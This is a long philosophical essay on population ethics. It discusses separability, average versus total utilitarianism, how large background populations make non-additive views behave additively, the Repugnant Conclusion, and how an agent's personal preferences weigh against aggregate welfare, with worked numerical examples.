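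Anyone who accepts the stronger requirement faces a weaker version of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 5, and start with 10 people at welfare level 100. Adding 950 people at 5 makes the world neither better nor worse. If sharing the total welfare equally doesn't make the world worse, a world where all 960 people have about 5.99 is at least as good, and raising them all to 6 makes it better. So a world of 960 people at 6 is better than a world of 10 people at 100.

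A higher critical level makes this less repugnant, because the people in the larger population have better lives. But if the critical level is 50, one person at 50 is better than a billion people at 49. Sakamoto finds it acceptable either to keep separability and accept the weak repugnant conclusion, or to give up separability and avoid it. The paper leaves the choice open.

### Should the ancient Egyptians matter?

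The case for separability rests on theorems and on an objection to average utilitarianism. The objection is that, on this view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, which gives the couple a reason to study Egyptology. Jeff McMahan raised the objection in 1981, and Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

Kalle Grill tried to meet the objection by averaging welfare within each generation and adding up the averages. The welfare of the ancient Egyptians then has no effect on the value of having a child today. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that it would still matter to the Egyptians' contemporaries. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the welfare of Egyptians across an ocean she couldn't cross. If animals count, a modern couple might have a reason not to have a child in a year when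 cicadas hatch, because their child would make less difference to the average of such a large generation.

Grill's view can also favour making everyone worse off. Suppose that two people in the first generation have welfare levels of 21 and 31, and one person in the second has 11. The two averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with 21 is instead born in the second generation and everyone has 1 unit less welfare, the averages become 30 and 15. The total rises to 45, even though the same three people exist and all of them are worse off.

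The observer who likes variety also faces the problem about ancient Egypt. If each kind of mind counts only once across all of history, whether a new city-lover adds 13 or only 10 depends on whether anyone in ancient Egypt loved cities. The observer could count only variety within a community, but would then have to explain why variety matters there even when nobody notices it.

Still, Tarsney and colleagues don't think everyone who finds the Egyptian case absurd must accept full separability. Someone might object only to inequality between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. On this view, it could be bad to create someone with a slightly good life if they would be much worse off than their neighbours. One may reject this view, but the neighbours' welfare doesn't seem irrelevant in the way the Egyptians' welfare does.

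This reply seems right, and it limits what the argument can prove. The Egyptian case supports ignoring people who stand in no morally significant relation to those affected, but the theorems require ignoring everyone who is unaffected, including neighbours. Even the condition about the dead goes further than the example, since it also covers people who were close to those affected, such as a recently dead mother.

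These relations don't divide minds neatly into communities, so we can't easily compromise by judging each community as a whole and adding up the results. You may trade with someone who trades with someone else, and so on to a person with whom you have no direct connection. Unless the chain has a gap, there is no natural place to separate one community from the next.

The dispute has large practical consequences. As Tarsney and Thomas explain, additive views can make securing the existence of a vast future population more important than any modest improvement for people today, whereas average utilitarianism may favour the modest improvement however many future lives are at stake. (Many non-additive views behave more like additive ones when there are enough other minds.)

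### Living every life once

*Population ethics and the value of variety* compares the choice between two lives at a happiness of 2 and one life at 3 with one person's choice between two years at 2 and one year at 3. For one person, two years at 1 seem clearly better than one year at 1.01, so the comparison appears to favour totals over averages.

In the comments on the post, Cleo Nardo describes a principle that takes this comparison literally. Under "Live Every Life Once", a planner should choose as if they would live every individual's life, one after another. The philosopher William MacAskill uses the idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

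Let p ▹ q mean living life p and then life q, and let v be the value that a self-interested person would give to a life or a sequence of lives. As Nardo notes, the principle is equivalent to total utilitarianism only if

v(p ▹ q) = v(p) + v(q)

This fails for anyone who prefers a new book to a reread one. Suppose p and q differ only in which book they contain. This person prefers p ▹ q to p ▹ p, and q ▹ p to q ▹ q. If the values added up, the first preference would require v(q) > v(p), and the second would require v(p) > v(q).

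A planner with this taste for novelty thinks it better for Alice and Bob to read different books than the same one. A planner with a taste for continuity, who would rather practise one religion throughout a long life than keep changing, thinks it better for them to share a religion. Total and average utilitarianism rank the options equally in both cases unless somebody's welfare changes.

The forest and city case shows how path dependence within one life becomes dependence between minds. Suppose the planner adds up the welfare of the lives in a world, but the first life of each kind is worth an extra 3 because it is new. This gives the same score as before, total welfare plus 3 for each kind of mind, which isn't additive.

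It can still be close to additive. With only forest-lovers and city-lovers available, the bonuses of two inhabited worlds can differ by at most 3, so the planner agrees with total utilitarianism whenever the worlds' totals differ by more than 3. In general, the closer v is to additive over a sequence of lives, the closer the principle is to total utilitarianism.

Some departures are much larger. If the planner discounts the future by 1% a year and each life lasts 80 years, the second life counts for 45% as much as the first. Living the lives in order of birth would then give most weight to people who lived early. The order would also matter to someone who prefers a sequence that gets better to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same lives.

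Whether we get an average or a total also depends on how we imagine combining the lives. Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being each person. Under expected utility theory, this leads to average utilitarianism, because the value of such a lottery is the average of the values of its outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues also use an equal chance of being anyone, but can get a total because they include the chance of not existing.

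Nardo thinks Live Every Life Once answers the Repugnant Conclusion in a way that falls between total and average utilitarianism, but closer to the total view. Another participant in the discussion described it as roughly two-thirds total and one-third average, and would have preferred the opposite proportions.

### Is another copy worth as much?

*Population ethics and the value of variety* considers a pill that causes amnesia after every year. Adding up happiness then seems less appealing to its author, because a person without memories may just repeat the same experiences. To the author, 10 equally happy people who are all different also seem more valuable than 10 who are exactly alike, and 100 identical copies of our universe don't seem much better than one.

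The post suggests that total and average utilitarianism may suit different goods. Eating the same ice cream twice could be twice as good as eating it once, even if you forget the first time. Watching a great film twice with amnesia in between seems less valuable than watching two great films. It would be horrible for a composer to write a song, forget it and then write the same song again.

One reply is that identical people may value their own lives as much as other people value theirs. Suppose we can rescue either 11 identical people or 10 different people. The 11 could reasonably say that we should rescue them because there are more of them. If each person has a welfare of 10 and the observer adds 3 for each kind of person, the 11 score 113 and the 10 score 130, so the observer rescues the 10. But none of the 10 is better off for being different from the others, so the extra value doesn't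 benefit any of them.

The same commenter doubted that 11 identical people are like one person who lives 11 times as long and keeps forgetting. The single person would want neither the repetition nor the amnesia, but the 11 people probably don't mind having copies. Another participant wasn't sure, because 100 identical people might prefer to save the one person who was different. A third thought that 11 copies whose experiences never diverged would be more like one person with especially intense experiences, but that people who were merely similar might not be alike enough for this to matter.

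The film and song examples also need separate treatment when there is more than one person. If Alice has seen a film, that doesn't spoil it for Bob, who is still seeing it for the first time, so we can count the pleasure of both. But if Bob independently writes the same song as Alice, the world has no more songs than before. The value of new creations is therefore a better reason to care about differences between minds than the value of new experiences is.

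Even so, a small bonus for variety may not change much. One commenter suggested that running another copy of an existing person on a computer might be 10,000 times cheaper than creating a new person. If each mind has a welfare of 10, the price of one new mind would buy 10,000 copies, which would add 100,000 to the total. The observer would choose the new mind only if the bonus for a new kind of mind were more than 99,990, instead of 3.

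## What changes when the population is very large

The observer who adds 3 for each kind of mind would rather add a city-lover to P than a slightly happier forest-lover. But suppose another planet, which the choice doesn't affect, already has some city-lovers. Adding another then brings no bonus, and the observer picks the happier forest-lover, just as a total utilitarian would. Tarsney and Thomas prove that many non-additive rankings change in a similar way when there are enough other minds, though the change is usually gradual.

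### Arguments from astronomical scale

In a 2020 draft of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas describe "arguments from astronomical scale". According to these arguments, if A affects far more minds than B, we can do much more good by working on A than on B. The main example is the long-term future. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, which would make the expected value of the future astronomically great. Bostrom has estimated that a civilization that settled space and created digital minds could support 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each.

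Such arguments are strong if value is additive, because doubling the number of future people with the same welfare doubles the value they contribute. On a non-additive view, it may not. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people with a welfare of 1. An agent can either raise them all to 2 or add n people with a welfare of 1.5. Raising them adds 10 billion to total welfare and adding people adds 1.5n, so a total utilitarian prefers adding people once n passes about 6.7 billion. An average utilitarian always prefers raising the existing people, because that brings the average to 2, while adding people leaves it below 1.5.

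Tarsney and Thomas's example has no background population of other minds, and adding one reverses the result. Suppose there are also 10 trillion minds with a welfare of 0 that neither option affects. Raising everyone else to 2 gives an average of about 0.001998, while adding 7 billion people gives a higher average of about 0.002047. The average utilitarian now prefers adding people once n passes about 6.7 billion, which is almost exactly the total utilitarian's threshold.

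The "always" claim is false even with a much smaller background population. With 4 billion minds at 0, the average utilitarian prefers adding people once n exceeds 140 billion.

### Why averages start to add up

Suppose the background population has N minds with an average welfare of c, and an agent adds x minds with a total welfare of T. The new average is

(cN + T) / (N + x)

Subtracting c, the old average, shows how much the average has changed:

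(T − cx) / (N + x)

The numerator is the new minds' total welfare minus c for each of them. This is their score under critical-level utilitarianism, with the background average as the critical level. The denominator is the size of the whole population. If N is huge, the denominator is almost the same whichever minds the agent adds, so the option with the higher critical-level score nearly always gives the higher average.

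To find out how large N must be, let X and Y be two groups the agent could add, with x and y members and critical-level scores K(X) and K(Y). If K(X) is higher, the average utilitarian agrees that X is better whenever

N > (x K(Y) − y K(X)) / (K(X) − K(Y))

For example, we can compare P with the smaller version of Q, which has 80 city-lovers. If the background minds have a welfare of 0, the critical-level scores equal the totals, which are 1,000 for P and 960 for Q. The formula gives (100 × 960 − 80 × 1,000) / 40, which is 400.

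| Background minds at 0 | Average with P | Average with the smaller Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 5 | 5.33 |
| 400 | 2 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

If the background minds have a welfare of 5 instead, the smaller Q has the higher critical-level score, so it stays ahead however many background minds there are. A large background therefore makes an average utilitarian behave additively, but which additive view they follow still depends on the background minds' welfare.

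Tarsney and Thomas define convergence between rankings relative to a type of background population, such as all populations with an average welfare of 5. One ranking converges with another if, for any X and Y, the first puts X + Z above Y + Z whenever the second does, provided Z is a large enough background population of that type. How large Z must be can depend on X and Y, and it must be larger when the comparison is close. The definition implies nothing about ties. They also prove a further kind of convergence, in which the two views come to agree on how much better one option is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain.

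### Inequality and other non-additive views

Variable-value views multiply average welfare by a number that rises with population size but never passes a ceiling. The score w × n / (n + 10), which blocked Parfit's Continuum Argument, is one example. These views behave like total utilitarianism when the population is small and like average utilitarianism when it is large, so they also converge with a critical-level view set at the background average. There is no general formula for how large the background must be for this convergence, because the multiplier can level off at an arbitrarily large population size. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson take two leading variable-value views, assume a very weak instance of Mere Addition, and add plausible figures for the size and welfare of the population over all time. Under these assumptions, both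 views are nearly totalist.

With egalitarian views, the whole spread of welfare in the background matters, not just its average. One such view in Tarsney and Thomas takes total welfare and subtracts a penalty for inequality. The penalty is the number of minds, times the average gap in welfare between two minds, times a constant that says how bad inequality is. Let the constant be one quarter, and suppose that half of a huge background population has a welfare of 0 and the other half has 20. One more mind then changes the score by about these amounts:

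| Newcomer's welfare | Change in score |
|---|---|
| −10 | −17.5 |
| 0 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 22.5 |

Going from −10 to 0 is worth 15, each of the next two steps is worth 10, and going from 20 to 30 is worth only 5. With a background population this large, the view therefore ranks additions as prioritarianism does. These values are fixed because one newcomer barely changes the spread of welfare among so many minds, so the next newcomer faces almost the same comparison. The same reasoning applies to any view that takes total or average welfare and subtracts a penalty that changes smoothly with the proportion of minds at each level.

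Not every egalitarian view becomes additive. Geometric rank-discounting multiplies the welfare of the worst-off mind by some fraction β, that of the second-worst-off by β², and so on. As the background grows, a better-off mind's weight relative to a worse-off mind's shrinks towards zero, and the view converges with a form of leximin. Suppose β is 0.9 and 86 people have a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 99 is then better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. With a large enough background, adding a single excellent life just below the best existing ones can be so bad that no number of even better lives makes up for it. Tarsney and Thomas say this "seems crazy" and call it the Snobbish Conclusion.

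### How many other minds there are

Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives a total of 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. They deliberately chose a low death rate, so the true numbers are probably higher. Fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive today.

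The background can also include minds that a choice affects, because only the number of minds certain to exist at each level of welfare matters. If a policy changes which birds hatch over the next century but not how many there are or how well they live, those birds are still part of the background.

The future population could be larger than the past one. Ten billion people at a time, each living for a century, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over the next billion years, fewer than the mammals that have already lived. But a civilization that reached Bostrom's 10⁵² lives would far outnumber everything that has lived on Earth. Tarsney and Thomas get a background population larger than that by including the rest of the universe, which seems to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If civilizations are common, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence. Tarsney and Thomas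 admit that this is speculative and are much less confident in it than in the animal numbers.

To see what these numbers imply, they ask how much welfare the current generation should give up to make an existential catastrophe slightly less likely. In their example, the current generation has 10¹⁰ people with a welfare of 1, the future would have 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2, the background minds have an average welfare of 0, and the chance of catastrophe is one half. The last column below applies their rates to a reduction of one in 100 million in that chance.

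| View | Background minds | Welfare each person should give up |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.00000002 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.00004 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 0.2 |
| Total | Any number | 0.2 |

With no background minds, the average utilitarian would give up almost nothing. With 10²⁰ background minds, they would agree with the total utilitarian. In the middle case, the sacrifice is 2,000 times larger than with no background minds, but it depends on the size of the background, and making the future a thousand times larger would hardly change it.

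So an average utilitarian can't dismiss arguments from astronomical scale just by rejecting additivity. But these arguments may not favour survival. If most background minds are small animals with short lives, their average welfare is probably close to 0 and may be slightly negative, so adding future people with good lives raises the average. If most background minds belong to advanced alien civilizations, the average could be anything. If it were 3, adding 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2 would lower it, and an average utilitarian would have a very strong reason not to create them.

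### Two ways to shrink the background

One objection is that a mouse shouldn't count as much as a person. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has suggested a weight of about one fiftieth. Tarsney and Thomas reply that unequal weights conflict with the ideal of equal consideration, and that the background is large even with them. Kagan's weight reduces the weighted number of mammals to about 10¹⁶. Weighting by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces it to about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. If only humans count, past humans still outnumber living ones by more than ten to one. A background of that size matters when a choice affects few people, but it is far too small to matter when the choice affects 10¹⁷.

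The other proposal is to ignore every mind we can't affect, such as those in the past or in distant galaxies. An average utilitarian would then maximize average welfare among the present and future minds our actions could reach. This would also explain why the ancient Egyptians seem irrelevant. However, it makes agents who share the same theory work against each other.

In an example from the paper, Ann can create one mind with a welfare of 0, who will be gone by the time Bo chooses, or one with a welfare of −1, who will live afterwards. Bo will then create either three minds with a welfare of 5 or one with a welfare of 6. If Ann creates the mind at 0, Bo will ignore it and create the single mind at 6, since 6 is a higher average than 5. If she creates the mind at −1, Bo will create the three at 5, because they raise the average to 3.5, while the single mind would raise it only to 2.5.

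Of the averages Ann cares about, creating the mind at 0 leads to 3 and creating the mind at −1 leads to 3.5, so she creates the miserable mind. Creating the mind at 0 and then the three at 5 would have been better by both Ann's standard and Bo's. Ann and Bo could be one agent at two times, so this is much like the inconsistency Dai found in the existing-minds rule. Tarsney and Thomas note that a single agent might avoid it by sticking to a plan, although two separate agents can't rely on that.

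They also argue that the restriction gives up the idea that we should make the world as a whole better, and that it wouldn't remove the background entirely. Most choices hardly change the number of wild animals at each level of welfare over the next hundred years, so at least 10¹² mammals would remain in the background.

### Manipulation by adding minds

Average utilitarians can be made to act differently by changing the background population. Suppose everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian, and the two groups can exchange messages but can't otherwise interact. The Andromedans could create an enormous number of small, short-lived animals with a welfare near 0 and send proof of it. The Milky Way's inhabitants would then have to choose as total utilitarians would.

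If the choice is small, this can happen without astronomical numbers. An average utilitarian who is about to create the smaller Q will create P instead once somebody has added 401 minds at 0. Adding those minds makes the world no worse by a total utilitarian's standard. If the average was positive, though, it makes the world worse by the average utilitarian's standard, so adopting that standard gives others a reason to do something that is bad by that same standard.

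Anyone with a separable ranking is immune to this, since they ignore unaffected minds. Tarsney and Thomas call the problem unwelcome but don't consider it a strong reason to reject non-additive views, because almost every agent is open to some kind of exploitation. That seems fair, although the problem shows that somebody else may have created the large background an agent finds.

### The Repugnant Conclusion with other people present

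Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only when there is no background population. Suppose 10,000 people have a welfare of 0. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about 0.1, while adding 1,200 people at 1 raises it to about 0.107, so an average utilitarian prefers the 1,200 drab lives. Even if ten people at −100 are added as well, 3,000 drab lives are enough to raise the average above 0.1.

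Bill Anglin noticed cases of this kind in 1977. Budolfson and Spears generalize them in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (2022). They count a view as implying the Repugnant Conclusion if, on that view, for any group of excellent lives, there is some background population to which adding enough barely good lives would be better than adding the excellent ones. Total, average and variable-value views all have this implication, as do their prioritarian and egalitarian versions.

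The proof relies on a condition called Convergence in Equivalence. For any population, there is a level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would make a population of the same size just as good. The condition requires this level to approach u as we keep adding people with welfare u. A view that violates it lets a tiny fraction of the population matter more than nearly everyone else. Some rank-based views violate it, but Budolfson and Spears argue that these views have equally repugnant implications.

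Average utilitarianism even has one bad implication that total utilitarianism lacks. If 1,000 people in the background have a welfare of −10, adding 10,000 lives at 0 raises the average to about −0.9, while adding ten people at 100 raises it only to about −8.9. Average utilitarianism therefore favors adding the 10,000 lives at 0 over adding the ten at 100, which a total utilitarian would choose.

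Budolfson and Spears conclude that since no plausible view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, it isn't a reason to reject any of them. A defender of average utilitarianism could object that the background population makes a moral difference. Parfit's original case replaces a world of excellent lives with a drab one, whereas here the drab lives improve a world that is even worse. The earlier paper *Repugnant Conclusions* (2021) dismisses this kind of distinction, calling the omission of cases with an unaffected group a "normatively irrelevant exclusion". Average utilitarians must deny this, because on their view unaffected people are relevant. But this is a weak defence if what bothered them was the trade of a few excellent lives for many drab ones, because the trade is the same with 10,000 strangers in the background, who gain nothing from it.

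Average utilitarianism is worse than the additive views in one respect. Tarsney and Thomas point out that an additive view with real-valued scores either implies the Repugnant Conclusion or has the drawback of a positive critical level, but not both. Average utilitarianism has a version of each problem, since it can favour adding drab lives over excellent ones when the background average is 0, and adding miserable lives over good ones when that average is positive.

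### Preferences about what minds value

The observer of P and Q adds up the scores of existing minds, and a large background population doesn't automatically stop the observer's preference from reversing. The forest-lovers favour P by 800 points and the city-lovers favour Q by 1,100. If 2,000 other minds exist throughout and each gives P one point more than Q, their 2,000 points outweigh the city-lovers' 1,100, so the observer prefers P whichever group is alive. If the other minds don't care about forests or cities, the preference still reverses, even if there are trillions of them. Adding minds can also make things worse, as when the forest-lovers' concern for one another broke down at 101 minds.

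Consider an agent with fixed tastes who wants the largest possible share of minds to love forests. Tarsney and Thomas treat value as a function of welfare, but they note that their formal results don't depend on this, so we can give each forest-lover a 1 and everyone else a 0. The average of these numbers is the share of forest-lovers, so the theorem about averages should apply to it. This extension is not in their paper, but it is easy to check directly.

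Let there be N minds, of which a share s love forests, so there are sN forest-lovers. The agent adds a forest-lovers and b other minds. The change in the share is

(sN + a) / (N + a + b) − s = (a(1 − s) − bs) / (N + a + b)

If a and b are small compared with N, this is approximately

(a(1 − s) − bs) / N

When a share s of N minds love forests, each new forest-lover raises that share by about (1 − s)/N, and each other newcomer lowers it by about s/N. These weights are nearly constant for small changes in the population, so the agent's ranking is nearly additive. With a million minds and a share of one half, adding 1,000 forest-lovers raises the share by 0.0004995, and the approximation gives 0.0005. But adding a million forest-lovers raises it by 0.25, while the approximation gives 0.5.

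The weights also change as the share does. Suppose the agent can add one forest-lover, or a group of three forest-lovers and two city-lovers. With a million minds, the approximate changes in the share, in millionths, are:

| Current share of forest-lovers | Add one forest-lover | Add the group of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

An agent that starts with a share of 0.1 prefers the group. Adding a million such groups raises the share to about 0.52, and the agent then prefers the single forest-lover, so its own choices have reversed its ranking of the two additions. When the share reaches 0.99, one newcomer who doesn't love forests cancels out the value of 99 new forest-lovers, so the agent will care more about keeping others out than about creating minds it likes.

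This is a milder kind of path dependence than the observer's. The share gives each population a single score, regardless of the order in which the minds arrived. The agent always agrees with its earlier self about which whole population is best, so it has no reason to rewrite itself. But the value of adding a given mind changes with the population, which no additive function can allow.

Whether the shift matters in practice depends on which minds the agent includes. If it includes every vertebrate that has ever lived, and only humans can share its values, even the roughly 10¹¹ humans born so far make up at most one mind in five billion. A new like-minded person then has a weight of almost 1, and a new person with other values has a weight just below 0, so the agent behaves as if it were counting like-minded people. This would change only if the agent could create like-minded people in numbers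 comparable to all past vertebrates. If the agent instead cares about the share among living humans, the background population is below 10¹⁰, and the weights could shift noticeably within a few generations.

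## Personal preferences against aggregate welfare

An agent that wants many minds to love forests may also care how well minds fare, and these concerns can conflict. Suppose it can settle an empty planet with P's forest-lovers or Q's city-lovers. Q would have 200 more units of welfare than P, but the agent would rather the universe had more forests.

People sometimes suggest that a large enough universe settles this conflict. They may mean that the welfare of the minds affected by the choice will outweigh the agent's love of forests if there are enough of them. Or they may mean that an agent with enough resources can have its forests and still create nearly as much welfare as possible. The two claims depend on different assumptions about what the agent wants.

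### When numbers outweigh a preference

Suppose the agent makes a single choice between forests and cities for every planet. Having forests is worth 0.2 to it, however many planets there are. It also gives each unit of welfare a fixed weight of 0.0005. With one planet, the extra welfare from cities is worth 0.1, so the agent chooses forests. With ten planets, the extra welfare is worth 1, so it chooses cities.

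Enough city-lovers can change the agent's choice here only because the agent already gives welfare a weight that doesn't shrink as their number grows. If the weight were zero, no number of them would change its choice. Even an agent that cares about others may keep its choice however many there are. For example, if it values a total welfare of W at 8W / (W + 10,000), that value rises with W but never reaches 8, so it can't outweigh a personal preference worth 8 or more.

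| Planets | Extra welfare from cities | Its value with a fixed weight | Its value with bounded concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

With bounded concern, the agent chooses forests for one planet, cities for ten, and forests again for a hundred or more. At that scale, the forest-lovers already have so much total welfare that adding more makes little difference to the agent. If having forests were worth more than 8, it would choose them at any scale.

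The personal preference may also grow with the number of planets. If each planet of forests is worth 0.2, a hundred of them are worth 20, twice the value of the extra welfare at the fixed weight. The ratio is the same for any number of planets. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that even selfish preferences can grow like this. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more and more galaxies as collector's items.

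### The price of a ceiling

Concern for others can seem fanatical if it has no ceiling, though a defender of aggregate welfare might say it shouldn't have one. *No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier Forethought essay in the same series, compares a guaranteed good society confined to our solar system with a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future across the universe and extinction otherwise. There are about 10²² stars within reach, so the gamble's expected value is at least 10¹⁷ times that of the guaranteed society, if a near-best future does at least as well per star. An agent whose concern is proportional to welfare would vastly prefer the gamble.

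A ceiling avoids this but causes other problems. Suppose a good society around one star gets halfway to the ceiling. People then settle all 10²² stars, but one star's worth of resources produces suffering instead of happiness. If the agent scores goods and bads separately, with a limit of 1 on each, the goods score almost 1 and the bads score −0.5 or worse. The whole future then scores less than 0.5 because of one star in 10²².

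The agent could instead subtract the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. But then if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out the happiness elsewhere, adding one pleasant solar system raises the future's score from zero to half the maximum. Forethought finds this jump strange and considers it more natural to score goods and bads separately, but points out that a future must then contain almost nothing bad to count as mostly great.

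The agent must also decide what the ceiling applies to. Forethought argues that if it applies to the welfare of the whole universe, and most of that welfare is beyond the agent's reach, the agent's concern will be approximately linear in practice, because a small enough part of a curve is nearly straight. This is right when the agent compares one amount of welfare with another, but it doesn't help welfare outweigh forests. If a billion units of welfare already exist elsewhere, the 20,000 extra units from a hundred planets of cities are worth less than 0.000000002 to the agent in the table, while forests are still worth 0.2.

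A large background population therefore makes this agent's ranking of small changes in welfare nearly additive, as it does for an average utilitarian, but it also makes the agent care less about those changes compared with anything else it wants.

### Population ethics as personal preference

Some participants in online discussions deny that there is a correct population ethics for the agent to follow. They think people have preferences about the future of the universe much as they have preferences about ice cream, and that these preferences need not obey simple rules. On this view, an agent that prefers P to Q is not necessarily mistaken. One participant complained that population ethicists rank worlds without asking for whom, or for what purpose, one world is better. He said that someone deciding whether to have a child thinks mainly about the life they want and the commitments they are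 willing to make.

Another participant asked whether he would reconsider if the child faced a life of intense suffering. He said he would, for the child's sake as well as his own. His answer shows that he cares about the welfare of someone who doesn't exist yet, but not that he gives every possible mind's welfare equal weight, so he could still prefer a world with less total welfare.

A utilitarian in one of these discussions compared ethics to arithmetic. If people used different counting rules and got a different answer for 5 + 3, he would think they were wrong, not that they had different tastes. He thinks the same about people who reject his ethical axioms. The comparison shows how a utilitarian can consistently disagree with the forest-loving agent, but it gives the agent no reason to adopt those axioms. A better challenge was whether someone who didn't mind suffering on future Tuesdays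 would be making a mistake. If so, some preferences can be wrong, though a love of forests seems much less strange than indifference to suffering on certain days.

Contrasting altruism with personal preferences is also misleading, because wanting others to do well is itself a personal preference. The agent that hesitates between P and Q is weighing two of its own preferences. Forethought describes a simple form of subjectivism on which one outcome is morally better than another if and only if you prefer it. On this view, the outcome the agent prefers after weighing is better by its own standard, and another agent may have a different standard.

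Suppose instead that morality is objective and total utilitarianism is true. The agent then ought to prefer Q, but it might not. Some philosophers think moral beliefs always motivate people at least a little, while others deny this. Forethought notes that people may come to believe they should give to charity and still not give. A utility function in the technical sense represents an agent's actual preferences, so a proof of utilitarianism would show that the agent ought to change its utility function, but would not change it.

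### Enough for both

The other claim about scale is that a rich enough agent hardly has to choose. Suppose its personal satisfaction from r units of resources is

1 − e^(−r)

The first unit of resources the mind spends on itself gives it 63% of everything it wants, and each further unit closes 63% of the remaining gap. It uses the rest of its resources to improve other minds' welfare, and values each unit spent on them at 0.001. It should therefore spend on itself until its satisfaction rises by only 0.001 per unit. This happens when e^(−r) = 0.001, where r is the number of units it spends on itself, so r is about 6.9.

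| Total resources | Kept by the agent | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.69% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 0.0007% |

With 6.9 units, the agent has 99.9% of what it wants. If it were a thousand times more selfish, it would keep 13.8 units, which is still only 0.0014% of a million. But if it didn't care about others at all, it would keep everything, because each extra unit would bring it slightly closer to full satisfaction.

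Forethought considers this argument for a world in which advanced AI has made the people in charge millions or billions of times richer than we are. It agrees that most resources will then go to whichever preferences are slowest to be satisfied, but doubts that these will be altruistic. Billionaires together have about $16 trillion. With a 5% return, they could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer, but they give away only about $50 billion.

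This is weak evidence, as Forethought says. Some billionaires may be saving to give more later, and none of them is nearly rich enough to own a galaxy. But the evidence still suggests that the formula above may not describe people very well. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers the alternative that people spend a fixed fraction of their resources on others. Someone who always kept 69% would keep 690,000 of a million units.

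The amount kept for personal use also depends on how many agents own the resources. If one agent owns a million units, it keeps 6.9. If a hundred such agents own 10,000 each and act separately, they keep 691 between them, because each has its own wants to satisfy. They would do better by agreeing to give more. If every agent gives up one unit, others receive a hundred units, which each agent values at 0.1 together. Under this agreement, each agent keeps 2.3 units, for a total of 230, which is still more than the single owner keeps.

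Greater wealth may also expose disagreements about welfare. Both hedonists and those who identify welfare with satisfied preferences want people to be healthy. But as Forethought points out, people with much more power over the world might pursue each ideal separately. The hedonistic ideal might lead to minds in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences would not consider a good use of the universe. Even with plenty to spend on aggregate welfare, the agent would still need to decide what counts as welfare.

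### Preferences about the whole universe

The model assumes that a fixed amount of resources can satisfy the agent almost completely. This is plausible for a wish to live among forests, but not for a wish that most minds everywhere love forests.

Suppose there is room for N minds. If they are all city-lovers with a welfare of 12, the total is 12N. If slightly more than half are forest-lovers with a welfare of 10, the total is about 11N. Satisfying the agent therefore loses about a twelfth of the possible welfare, whether N is a hundred or a hundred trillion. Since abundance doesn't reduce that fraction, the question is again whether the agent's concern for welfare grows with the number of minds.

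A preference for the largest possible share has a similar effect. Suppose the agent's satisfaction equals the fraction of all resources it devotes to its own purposes, and other minds get no benefit from those resources. With 10 units, each one adds 0.1 to its satisfaction, so it keeps them all. With a million units, each adds only 0.000001, which is less than the 0.001 it gains by using a unit to help others, so it gives them all away. The agent never gets most of what it wants both for itself and for others. In the larger universe, its personal preference goes unsatisfied because the welfare of others outweighs it.

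Some preferences are even harder to accommodate. If an agent wants there to be no city-lovers anywhere, a single city-lover in a distant galaxy completely frustrates that preference. This rules out a solution that Forethought suggests for other disagreements, in which people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way and total utilitarians could have every other galaxy within reach. According to *No Easy Eutopia*, there are 20 billion of those, so the utilitarians would lose almost nothing. But the division works only if the people in the Milky Way don't mind what happens elsewhere. If they can't bear the thought of digital minds in other galaxies, and the utilitarians want to fill those galaxies with them, the people in the Milky Way will be dissatisfied.

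Competitive preferences cause the same problem. Two people who each want to have more galaxy-sized works of art than the other can't both succeed, however many galaxies there are.

The agent may still accept compensation. If the absence of city-lovers is worth 1 to it, and it values each unit of other minds' welfare at 0.001, it would tolerate some city-lovers in exchange for more than 1,000 extra units of welfare. It would consider itself better off overall but still wish the city-lovers didn't exist.

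### Minds that gain more from the same resources

So far the agent has chosen between minds that fare about equally well. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers "super-beneficiaries", minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They resemble the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

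Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. They might take fewer resources to support. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They might also think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting thousands of years of experience into one. Their designers could give them more intense pleasures and remove the boredom that makes human pleasures fade. If welfare is preference satisfaction, they could want things that are easy to provide, such as the existence of at least fourteen stars. An agent following the residents' rule could use this last method to raise its score without improving anything else.

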